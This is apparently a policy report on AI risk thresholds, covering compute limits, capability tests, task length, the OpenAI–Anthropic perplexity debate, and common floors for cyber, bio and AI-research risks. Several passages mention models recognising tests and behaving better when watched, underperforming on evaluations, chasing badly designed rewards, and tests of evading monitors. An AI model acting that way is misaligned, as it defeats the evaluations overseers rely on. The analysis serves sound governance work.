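The American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP already misses capable models. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier. A commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the largest Claude models may still have crossed the threshold, since McCandlish said only "most". Even so, the threshold fails as a trigger if it misses some of the year's leading models.

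Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he thinks Anthropic trains models more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible, but progress would offset the tenfold cut in about 25 months at the threefold yearly rate, or about 15 months at the sixfold rate.

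Training compute also leaves out the computing a model does while answering. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so the 100-billion-parameter model above uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP on a 1,000-token reply. If a user lets it reason for a million tokens, it uses a thousand times as much and may solve a much harder problem, but its training total is still 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose longer reasoning makes up for a threefold cut in training compute. After two years of threefold annual progress, an ability that once took 10²⁵ FLOP of training would need 3.7 × 10²³ instead of 1.1 × 10²⁴.

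Negotiators would also have to agree on how to count training operations. A developer can train a very large model and use its output to teach a smaller one, whose own training run looks small if counted alone. Chips can also perform more operations per second by using less precise numbers, but a plain count treats these operations the same as more precise ones. If two countries settled these points differently, the same model could be above the threshold in one and below it in the other.

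### Tests of dangerous abilities

The most direct trigger is a test of the ability itself. For cyberattacks, evaluators can build a copy of a company's network, give the model hacking tools and record how far it gets without help. For biology, they can run an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who do not. If 5 of 50 novices complete a laboratory procedure using only the internet, and 15 of 50 complete it with the model's help, the model has tripled the success rate.

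A test's result depends heavily on how hard the evaluators try. Suppose a model breaks into the test network in 10% of attempts. If the rule allows only one attempt, the model would probably pass as safe. An attacker who can make 20 independent attempts would have an 88% chance of getting in at least once. A shared threshold therefore has to specify the number of attempts and the budget.

These tests track danger better than any available alternative, but they come late. Evaluators can test partly trained models, but their abilities can still grow considerably in the last stages of training. Models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it, a problem that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects to get worse.

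Tests also saturate, meaning that scores cluster near the maximum and no longer distinguish between models. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, compared with 25% for random guessing. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, but GPT-4.1 scored only 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

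A saturated test can still help rule out danger from weak models, because a model that fails an easy cyber exercise is unlikely to manage a real attack. But it is useless for strong models. When every new model passes, evaluators cannot tell whether a model is slightly or far above the test's level, and they have to build a harder test. The evaluation group METR is already having trouble keeping up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are also getting harder to measure.

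### The length of task an AI can complete

METR designed another measure partly to avoid saturation. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks, ranging from software steps that take a person a few seconds to research problems on which experts can make progress in eight hours. METR rates each task by how long a human expert needs, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

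Suppose a model completes 70% of the tasks that take people 4 hours and 30% of those that take 36 hours. The model's score is 12 hours, the point where a standard curve through those results crosses 50%. The same curve reaches 80% at only about 2 hours. A rule that used "12-hour tasks" as its trigger without giving a success rate could therefore be read in very different ways.

A scale in hours has no upper limit, so officials can use it to forecast. If the length of tasks that models can handle keeps doubling every four to seven months, as the UN panel estimates, a model that can handle 12-hour tasks would be followed in roughly 7 to 12 months by one that can handle 40-hour tasks, the length of a working week. That would give officials enough time to prepare a test but not to negotiate a treaty.

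The tasks only go up to a certain length, though, so estimates for the most capable models are imprecise. Understanding AI reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in early 2026, at about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or 15 to 26 months of progress. If the threshold were 40 hours, nobody could say with confidence whether the model had crossed it. Narrowing the range would require paying experts to spend days or weeks on each of many new tasks.

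Task length is also a better guide to some dangers than to others. METR's tasks are mostly software and research work, so it is relevant to automated AI research and long cyberattacks. It is a poor guide to biological weapons, where a model might do most of the harm with a short, correct answer to a question that has stalled someone for months.

### Perplexity

OpenAI has proposed perplexity as a trigger, which developers can measure before a model is finished. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. Suppose a passage has four tokens and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The product of these probabilities is 1/64. The model's perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.83, as if it had been choosing each time among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave every correct token a probability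 of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call log-perplexity or loss. In the example, it falls from 1.04 to 0.69. They measure it after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches the model to solve problems and act as an assistant.

Pachocki made the case for perplexity on 22 November 2026 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that pretraining creates a model's underlying ability, while later methods mostly draw it out. GPT-3.5, with a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on a sample of OpenAI's own code, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. A model at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further major abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but says he does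 not know what they will be.

He therefore proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to today's method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. He gave no value for the first limit. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds, citing Reuters, that the proposal did not specify how to measure the milestone or who would verify it.

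OpenAI adopted the idea as a company on 30 November. Its *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits, which would change over time, on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and says that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. It calls perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ" and proposes using it alongside other evaluations. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor the model.

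A milestone based on pretraining loss is attractive because it gives early warning without anyone having to guess which danger will come next. OpenAI's own figures show that the warning might be short. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the company's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. An unreleased OpenAI model had a loss of 0.732 in November. From there, the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the newer rate, or about 17 months at the older one.

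Capability indexes show no jump in 2026 to match the one in perplexity. As a possible explanation, METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra tokens while answering, which perplexity does not capture (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). If they are right, a regulator who watched only perplexity would have seen a sudden acceleration this year and missed much of the progress before it.

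Comparing different companies' models is even harder, because each company splits text into tokens differently. One company's system might split a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, while another's splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.00. Both models have a total loss of 200, so they predict the passage equally well, but the first appears much better because its average loss per token is lower. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes gives both models the same score, 0.20, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested reporting a figure of this kind.

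Everyone would also have to use the same hidden text. Microsoft could report 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's scale only because OpenAI let it use the test set and the two companies split text in the same way. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the test set is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape may be an artefact of the measurement. An international version would have to replace OpenAI's private code with text in several languages, kept out of every developer's training data.

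### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the disclosure, published Anthropic's own losses and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued against basing a limit on it. The table gives some of his figures, as 机器之心 reported them. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Each company measured loss on its own data, so losses are comparable only within a company.

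| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 0.237 | 179.4 |
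| Unreleased model, November 2026 | Anthropic | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Kaplan's first objection is that loss does not reflect what reinforcement learning adds. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, yet their scores range from 127 to 149. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as saying that loss tends to set a lower bound on ability but no upper bound. Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses advances made outside pretraining, so the two scientists' disagreement is over how much a limit can rely on loss.

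His second objection is that developers could game a limit on loss. A developer could change how it ends pretraining, or train the model partly on a different objective, and so report a worse loss without weakening the finished product. Customers do not pay for low loss, so this would hardly hurt sales. A company could lower its score on a capability index only by selling a worse product or lying about it. Kaplan gives no example of anyone manipulating loss, but no one has had a reason to so far.

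Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated audits, larger models showed less misaligned behaviour, with scores of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This evidence is thin because it covers four models from one company, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it knew. Kaplan acknowledges this problem and accepts OpenAI's finding that models with lower loss can do more without writing their reasoning down, but he thinks stronger monitoring models can make up for this.

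Kaplan would replace a limit on loss alone with a combination of three measures: a capability index for finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a record of how much AI speeds up AI research. He would keep loss as an early warning. His case against a limit based only on perplexity is convincing, although OpenAI had not proposed one. The index also has faults, because its component tests saturate and its scores depend on the settings used to run each model. Anthropic ran Claude at its best internal settings and OpenAI's models at their public ones, which may favor Claude. The index also comes late, since a company has to finish a model before scoring it.

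### What experts thought in 2024

Researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and the University of Oxford surveyed experts for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025). They invited 379 people, 268 from an OECD network of AI experts and 111 other AI researchers. Between mid-September and mid-October 2024, 166 of them rated some or all of 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Anyone could also answer six open questions online, and 45 people did.

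The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (average score 1.56). They also wanted thresholds to be future-proof (1.47) and enforceable (1.46). They rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and, less firmly, letting governments do so (−0.42) or using a single compute threshold (−0.53). Most wanted different types of threshold for different purposes, such as choosing which models need closer scrutiny and deciding whether to release a model.

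The experts disagreed most over whether some thresholds should use compute at all. Respondents from companies leaned slightly against using it to pick out models for further scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else was in favour (0.79). In the online consultation, 25 people called compute an imperfect proxy for risk and 26 said it should complement other thresholds, while only 3 thought it was enough by itself. The experts were nearly as divided over whether crossing a capability threshold should lead a developer to pause.

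Of the respondents who gave a country, 61% lived in the United States, Britain or France, so the survey may not represent opinion elsewhere. Schuett and colleagues also warn that the questions may have suggested that thresholds are desirable. OpenAI had only just released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, when the survey opened, so respondents could not have known how far reinforcement learning would weaken the link between compute and ability. Those who doubted compute as a trigger in 2024 would have better evidence for their doubts now.

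### A cheap filter and a closer test

The table applies the five criteria to each candidate. The discussion of the common floor covers two other possible triggers, expected harm and the rate of AI progress.

| Trigger | Tracks danger | Available early | Hard to game | Outsiders can check | Same everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Weakly, and less each year | Before training | Partly | Yes, from chip and power records | If counting rules match |
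| Tests of dangerous abilities | Best of the five | Mostly after training | Partly, since models can underperform | With access to the model | If the method is identical |
| Task length | Well for research and hacking, badly for biology | Mostly after training | Partly | With access to the model | If the tasks are identical |
| Perplexity | Only as a lower bound on ability | During training | No | Only with shared hidden text | Not yet |
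| Capability index | Measures general ability | After training | Fairly | With access to the model | If tests and settings match |

Since no measure does well on every criterion, a scheme can use one that is easy to apply to decide which models need attention, then one that takes more work to decide which requirements apply to them. Compute is the obvious first filter. It's better to set the compute threshold too low, which leads to some unnecessary testing, than too high, which can let a dangerous model through.

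Suppose developers train 200 sizeable models in a year, and 4 of them could carry out a whole cyberattack unaided. A filter at 10²⁶ FLOP selects 10 models, including 2 of the dangerous ones, while a filter at 10²⁵ selects 40, including all 4. If each full test takes 20 business days, the period the EU Code treats as long enough for most evaluations, testing the 30 extra models adds 600 business days of work, spread across many teams. This is expensive, but it costs little compared with training frontier models.

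These numbers are invented, but a real filter at 10²⁵ will also miss models as methods improve. No easily obtained measure should therefore be enough on its own to exempt a model. Either high compute or low loss would be enough to send a model to full testing. Models that met neither condition could take a short run of standard benchmarks, and those that scored close to a model already known to be dangerous would go on to the full tests. The smallest models could skip the benchmarks too. Developers would have little to gain from reporting a worse loss, because the number could only add to their duties.

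The closer test would then measure the dangerous ability itself. It needs a rule for unclear results, which are likely to be common. If the plausible range for task length runs from 5 to 66 hours and the threshold is 40 hours, the scheme could treat the model as having crossed it until someone produces a better measurement. Developers of some harmless models would face heavier duties for a while, but this would give the developer, who has the most money and the best access to the model, a reason to pay for harder tests.

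## Setting one common floor from differing company thresholds

A test of hacking ability needs a pass mark, and each AI company now sets its own, as California and New York law allow. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the companies' safety policies were a foundation for both states' laws and for the EU's AI Act, so differences between the policies matter well beyond the companies.

One remedy is a common floor, meaning a minimum threshold that applies to every developer and is measured the same way for all of them. Each developer could still be stricter. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to derive a floor from the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They produced one for cyberattacks and a quite different one for automated AI research, but none for biological weapons.

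### The companies' cyber thresholds

The table summarises the cyber thresholds that Anterola and colleagues quote and gives the latest version of each policy. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a software flaw unknown to the software's maker.

| Company and level | What crosses the line | Kind of threshold | Latest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold in its voluntary policy | None | July 2026, still none |
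| Google DeepMind, level 1 | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Harm | April 2026, same wording |
| OpenAI, High | Automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Ability | April 2025, still in use |
| OpenAI, Critical | Developing working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems unaided, or carrying out new attack strategies from a general goal alone | Ability | April 2025, restated August 2026 |

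Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached Critical.

Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but it doesn't name a level of hacking ability that would call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic does have cyber safeguards outside that policy. The company says its separate document for complying with California's SB 53 covers cyber offence with a tiered system for evaluating models. SecurityBrief New Zealand also reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 model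 sorts cyber requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign, and responds differently to each.

The gap had practical effects in April 2026. Britain's government-run AI Security Institute tests AI models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released on 7 April, completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, completed it in 2 of 10. OpenAI rated its model High, added safeguards and set up a trusted-access programme. Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's definition of High, but Anthropic's voluntary policy required nothing in response.

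A single model can also cross one company's threshold but not another's. For example, a model might be able to break into reasonably hardened networks unaided but use $50,000 of computing each time, more than a criminal would pay a human hacker. It would cross OpenAI's High threshold, which depends on what a model can do, but might not cross Google DeepMind's, because few criminals would use it and it would add little harm.

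Added harm also depends on what a model is compared with. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) compares it with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's draft scheme for rating jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safeguards) compares the help a user gets with what is already widely available. Anthropic's example, reported by IT Brief New Zealand, is Log4Shell, a well-known software flaw. A model that found the flaw before it was disclosed would have helped attackers a great deal, but one that finds it today gives them nothing new.

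A baseline that moves with each new model makes sense for rating a jailbreak but would be dangerous in a common floor. If five successive models each made possible $0.8 billion more harm a year than the one before, none would cross a $1 billion threshold, but together they would add $4 billion a year.

### Calculating expected harm

Anterola and colleagues translate the thresholds into a single unit, the extra harm a model would cause in an average year. For each type of attack they multiply three numbers:

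E[H] = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm per success. With stolen passwords, for example, the expected harm is $80 billion a year if there are 80 million attempts a year, 10% of them succeed, and each success does $10,000 of harm.

The harm due to AI is the difference between a world with the model and a world without AI, added up over every type of attack:

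Added harm = Σ (E[H] with AI − E[H] without AI)

A final multiplier, s, adjusts for how the company releases the model. It is 1 if anyone can use the model through the company's servers (a public API), 2 if the company publishes the weights, and close to 0 if only the company's staff have access.

Harm under a given release = s × harm under public access

The next table shows the calculation for a publicly accessible model as capable as Mythos Preview. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

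| Type of attack | Attempts a year without AI | Harm per success | Harm without AI | Extra attempts due to AI | Success rate of extra attempts | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen passwords | 80 million | $10,000 | $80bn | 20% | 12% | $19.2bn |
| Common malware | 20 million | $20,000 | $40bn | 15% | 12% | $7.2bn |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | $250,000 | $85bn | 15% | 20% | $15.0bn |
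| Ransomware, smaller firms | 500,000 | $550,000 | $55bn | 10% | 30% | $8.25bn |
| Ransomware, large firms | 50,000 | $4 million | $100bn | 10% | 60% | $12.0bn |
| Data theft, large firms | 25,000 | $4 million | $50bn | 10% | 60% | $6.0bn |
| Four types of elite and state-level attack | 3,272 | $50 million to $10bn | $90bn | 2–5% | 0.1–1% | $0.25bn |
| Total | | | $500bn | | | $67.9bn |

The researchers compare the added harm with a figure of $1 billion a year, which they take from SB 53. The harm from public access is about 68 times that. Compared with public access, publishing the weights would double the harm to $135.8 billion, and ordinary safety filters would cut it only to $39.3 billion. Trusted access, in which the company checks who its customers are, would cut it to $0.32 billion. To stay under $1 billion, a company would have to remove about 98.5% of the exposure that public access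 creates.

### What is measured and what is assumed

Only two of these inputs come from outside evidence. One is the $500 billion total, a published estimate that combines a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and worldwide spending on cybersecurity. Its 90% confidence range is $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI recorded only $16.6 billion of reported losses in 2024, which the researchers treat as a lower bound. The other is the 60% success rate against large firms, based on 6 completed attacks out of 10 in the simulation.

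Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they chose everything else. They picked the attempts, success rates and costs so that the rows would add up to $500 billion, and they have no measurements to support the extra attempts or the release multipliers.

The baseline is the easiest input to vary because every figure scales with it. With a baseline of $100 billion a year, the added harm from public access falls to $13.6 billion, and with $1 trillion it rises to $135.8 billion. The conclusion about public access is the same across this range.

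The conclusion about trusted access is much more sensitive to assumptions. The researchers assume that trusted access lets through only 0.1% of the harm from the low-skill attackers in the table's first two rows. If 3% got through, its total would rise from $0.32 billion to about $1.08 billion, just over the threshold. Nobody has published a measurement that shows which percentage is closer to the truth.

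The table counts only extra attempts, which assumes that criminals already at work gain nothing from AI. If the existing attempts in the first six rows also succeeded at the higher rates, they would add another $96.5 billion, for a total of about $164 billion. The calculation also leaves out AI's help to defenders, which would reduce the harm. The researchers accept that this omission matters most for common fraud and malware, the source of 73% of the added harm. But even if defenders cancelled out all the harm in the first four rows, about $18 billion would remain.

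More seriously, the total hardly depends on the ability that the companies' thresholds describe. If the model never completed the simulated attack, the 60% rates would fall to zero and the added harm would drop from $67.9 billion to $49.9 billion, still 50 times the reference level. Most of the added harm comes from cheap fraud, which doesn't require a model that can take over a corporate network. A regulator who relied on these dollar figures would have restricted much weaker models long ago.

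### The cyber floor

Anterola and colleagues therefore use success at the simulated attack as the trigger, rather than the dollar figure. A model crosses their lowest floor when it completes the whole attack at a success rate distinguishable from zero, using a budget of 100 million tokens, fixed software tools and a preset number of attempts. Crossing the floor would bring in stronger safeguards but would not by itself decide whether a company may release the model. No model had completed the simulation before 2026, so the researchers consider the first success a real change in ability and a threshold that is easier to defend than an arbitrary figure such as 5%. Under this rule, both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would have triggered safeguards in April.

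The token budget matters because testers have found no point at which extra tokens stop helping. An attacker who pays for a billion tokens may succeed with a model that failed every test at 100 million.

The rule is meant to avoid relying on one lucky run, so it requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the model's success rate to be above zero. With the chosen interval, however, a single completed attack is enough to meet that requirement. This is still a sensible trigger, since one success shows that the model can complete the attack. The greater danger is missing a capable model. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all 10 attempts, but only an 8% chance of failing all 50. Negotiators should therefore insist on more than 10 attempts.

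Since two companies' models had crossed this floor by April, it probably no longer separates one leading model from another. The researchers propose two higher levels, one for finding software flaws unaided and one for breaking into hardened targets from start to finish. They suggest measuring the first with CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks based on real flaws, but give no pass mark. The best models succeeded on about 20% of attempts. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives an example of a pass mark, which a model reaches when it has a 50% success rate on hacking challenges that take a median human expert eight hours.

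### Why there is no floor for biological weapons

The companies' wording is closest on biological weapons. All three have a lower threshold for a model that gives serious help to people with limited training or resources. But the method used to set a common floor for cyber did not yield one for biological weapons, because almost all the numbers it needs are missing.

The same formula applies to biological attacks, with harm counted in casualties. Attackers have to get through six stages, from planning and acquiring material to delivery and avoiding detection, and their chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. For cybercrime, researchers can check such estimates against breach reports and insurance claims. Almost nobody has attempted a sophisticated biological attack, so experts have no observed success rate or casualty figures to check their estimates against.

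No biological test matches the simulated network attack. Anterola and colleagues looked for one that covered the whole process, had been validated by outsiders and had not yet been mastered by models, but found none. On a test of practical virology knowledge, leading models score about 52% and human experts about 22%, but the test covers only one stage. Anthropic's own trials come closest to covering the whole process, though only Anthropic runs them. In those trials, Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores on a laboratory protocol by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 multiplied them by 1.97, just short of the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were so small that both the rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and the later fall could be due to chance.

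The researchers would like a floor for which panels of experts estimate how much a model helps at each stage and a computer simulation combines their estimates. The floor would apply if the model multiplied the overall chance of success by a preset factor, such as two, with most of the gain in the physical stages of acquiring, producing and delivering a weapon.

They exclude gains in planning because they think such gains barely change the chance of success while the physical stages remain hard, which is only partly right. If planning works 30% of the time and everything after it works 0.05% of the time, an attempt has a 1.5 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. Raising planning to 90% triples that chance to 4.5 in 10,000, and triples the expected casualties with it. Planning cannot improve much beyond 90%, whereas the physical stages could improve many times over, which is a good reason to watch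 the physical stages most closely but not to ignore planning.

Governments can set interim thresholds before the missing studies are done. CFG's *AI risk thresholds*, a set of proposals from a European think tank, points out that regulators in radiology and food safety use expert consensus to set interim limits where experimental data are limited. The companies already do something similar. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for biology without definitive evidence that it had reached that level, and Anthropic provisionally declared that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's lower threshold. An interim international rule could make this the default by treating any frontier model as over the lower threshold until its developer shows otherwise.

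### The rate of progress as a trigger

Automated AI research has no single route to harm to put into the formula, so Anterola and colleagues look for a sudden increase in the speed of AI progress, which all three companies already mention in their policies. Google DeepMind's threshold is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". OpenAI's is producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's is two years' progress in one year, if automation is a plausible cause.

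The researchers reconcile the last two by calculating the extra progress each implies. If normal progress is one unit a month, doubling it for a year produces 24 units instead of 12, a gain of 12. Progress at five times the normal rate for three months produces 15 units instead of 3, also a gain of 12. They choose five times the normal rate for at least three months because it is less demanding for companies and all three could accept it.

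The test has three steps:

1. Measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index.
2. Fit a line to the company's scores over a fixed past period to find its normal yearly gain, r₀. If the period moved forward with time, steady acceleration would keep raising the baseline and might never trigger the rule.
3. Divide the newest frontier model's gain over an earlier one by the time between them to get its rate, r. The company crosses the threshold if r / r₀ is at least 5 and the gap is at least three months.

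For Mythos Preview, the researchers used Anthropic's own version of the index. The model scored 161, while Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145 when it came out 134 days earlier. That 16-point gain equals 43.6 points a year. For the baseline, they used only two older models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The score rose from 122 to 138 in the 357 days between them, or 16.4 points a year. The ratio of the two rates is 2.7, well short of 5, which would have required a score of about 175.

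The rule does not cover acceleration that is slower but lasts longer. In November 2026 an unreleased Anthropic model scored 186.3, according to figures Jared Kaplan published in December. If the scale has stayed roughly the same, that is 41 points above Opus 4.5 in about a year, or 2.5 times the baseline rate. About 25 of those points are beyond the baseline, more than the 16 extra points that three months at five times the baseline would add, yet the floor would not apply. Some of the gain may come from more computing power, but faster progress leaves less time to prepare defences whatever its cause. Adding a second condition, such as twice the baseline for a full year, would close this gap.

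The companies' policies have also changed. Under its policy in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic compares progress with both the rate it would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without major help from AI. The second rate is harder to exceed than an ordinary trend, so the two companies' thresholds now match less closely. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have a threshold for models that could replace their research staff, however fast progress is, which the proposed floor leaves out.

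Companies could also influence the result by choosing when to release a model. If Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back for another 134 days, its measured rate would have halved. The researchers would prefer to use the date a model becomes available inside the company, but outsiders often don't know it. A company that caught up with its rivals by copying their methods could trigger the rule by accident, but it could easily explain this to an auditor.

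### Who could check the floor, and who sets the level

An outside laboratory can repeat the simulated attack and calculate the rate of progress, but it can't observe the expected harm. Estimates of the annual cost of cybercrime range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so nobody could detect an extra $68 billion in the statistics, let alone attribute it to one model.

Auditors could, however, check the safeguards. To test whether trusted access removes 98.5% of the exposure, they would need to know how often false identities get through, how often jailbreaks work and how many accounts criminals steal. Anterola and colleagues warn that some of these figures may not be public, and that no current body could compel companies to supply them for a shared floor. For now, much depends on the companies' own judgement. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, criticises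 that company's policy for this.

No calculation can determine how much harm is acceptable. SB 53 applies its $1 billion figure to a single incident, while the researchers apply it to a year's total made up mostly of small frauds. They acknowledge the mismatch and use the figure only as a rough guide. A limit of $500 million would halve the permitted exposure to about 0.7%, and a limit of $300 million would rule out trusted access even under the researchers' central estimates. Choosing a limit is a political decision, and the experts surveyed in 2024 did not want companies or governments to make that choice alone. CFG notes that in aviation, nuclear power, food and medicines, risk thresholds are set internationally, and states adopt them through treaties or their own regulations.

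### Whether a floor would become a ceiling

A company that is stricter than the common floor takes on burdens that its rivals avoid, and all three companies' policies already account for rivals. Google DeepMind may judge a release acceptable partly because similar models with weaker safeguards are already available. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to announce the change and remain more protective than that developer. Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

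These clauses give each company a reason to move towards its least careful competitor. A floor would limit how far companies could move, provided it covered that competitor too, but they could all still settle at the minimum. That would be an improvement where a company has no threshold, but a loss where a company would otherwise have done more.

Governments could turn a floor into a ceiling more directly by forbidding stricter rules. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic argued that Congress should override state laws only if the federal regime is at least as strict as the strongest measures in the proposal, and only for the functions the regime covers. An international agreement could go further and state that any country may set stricter requirements.

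States that value harms differently would struggle to use the same dollar calculation. A ransomware attack that closes a hospital might be recorded as a $4 million loss in a rich country but a $400,000 loss in a country with a tenth of the income, even if as many patients suffer. Counting casualties avoids part of the problem, but states would still disagree about how to weigh deaths against stolen money or secrets.

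Governments could share the lowest cyber floor without agreeing on how much harm is acceptable, because that floor depends on whether a model completed a simulated attack, not on what the damage would cost. The higher levels will be harder to agree on. Once most leading models can complete the simulated attack, negotiators will have to choose between pass marks such as 20% and 50%, and each government's choice will depend on how much harm it is willing to accept.

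## Attaching requirements to each milestone

A common floor determines when a model needs stronger safeguards. Negotiators still have to specify those safeguards, how a developer proves they work, and what happens if it can't.

### The if-then commitment

Most proposals use the if-then commitment, the kind of promise companies made at Seoul. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He calls the ability that triggers the commitment a tripwire. If a model has that ability before the safeguards are ready, the developer delays release or stops development until they are.

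Karnofsky's main example of a tripwire is a model that could advise a non-expert well enough to give them a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. This person has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no deep expertise in biology or chemistry. A developer could offer such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and could store it at all only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

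Nobody can test for this tripwire directly, because volunteers would have to make a weapon. Karnofsky suggests substitutes, such as laboratory work on a harmless germ that poses similar difficulties. A human expert could also play the AI's part over a chat service, which would show where advice helps most. The easiest substitute to run is a quiz, but it can only show that weak models fall short of the tripwire.

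People who disagree about how near a danger is can accept the same commitment, because those who think it is distant expect the commitment to cost little, and those who think it is near consider a higher cost justified. Suppose, with invented figures, that tests cost $5 million a year and safeguards cost $500 million once a model crosses the tripwire. A government that sees a 2% chance of this within five years expects to impose costs of about $35 million over that period, mostly for tests. A government that sees an 80% chance expects $425 million, but it also believes that the danger is real and the money well spent.

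Both governments still have to agree on which ability is dangerous and what would show that a model has it, and the more skeptical one has a reason to push for a high tripwire. The Carnegie Endowment paper says that no test can fully rule out a dangerous ability, so people who think the risk is huge and imminent may find the approach too lax. It also says if-then commitments suit a small number of discrete catastrophes better than harm that builds up over many small incidents. They are therefore a poor fit for cheap online fraud, even though fraud accounted for much of the estimated cyber damage in the calculation behind the common floor.

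### An illustrative ladder

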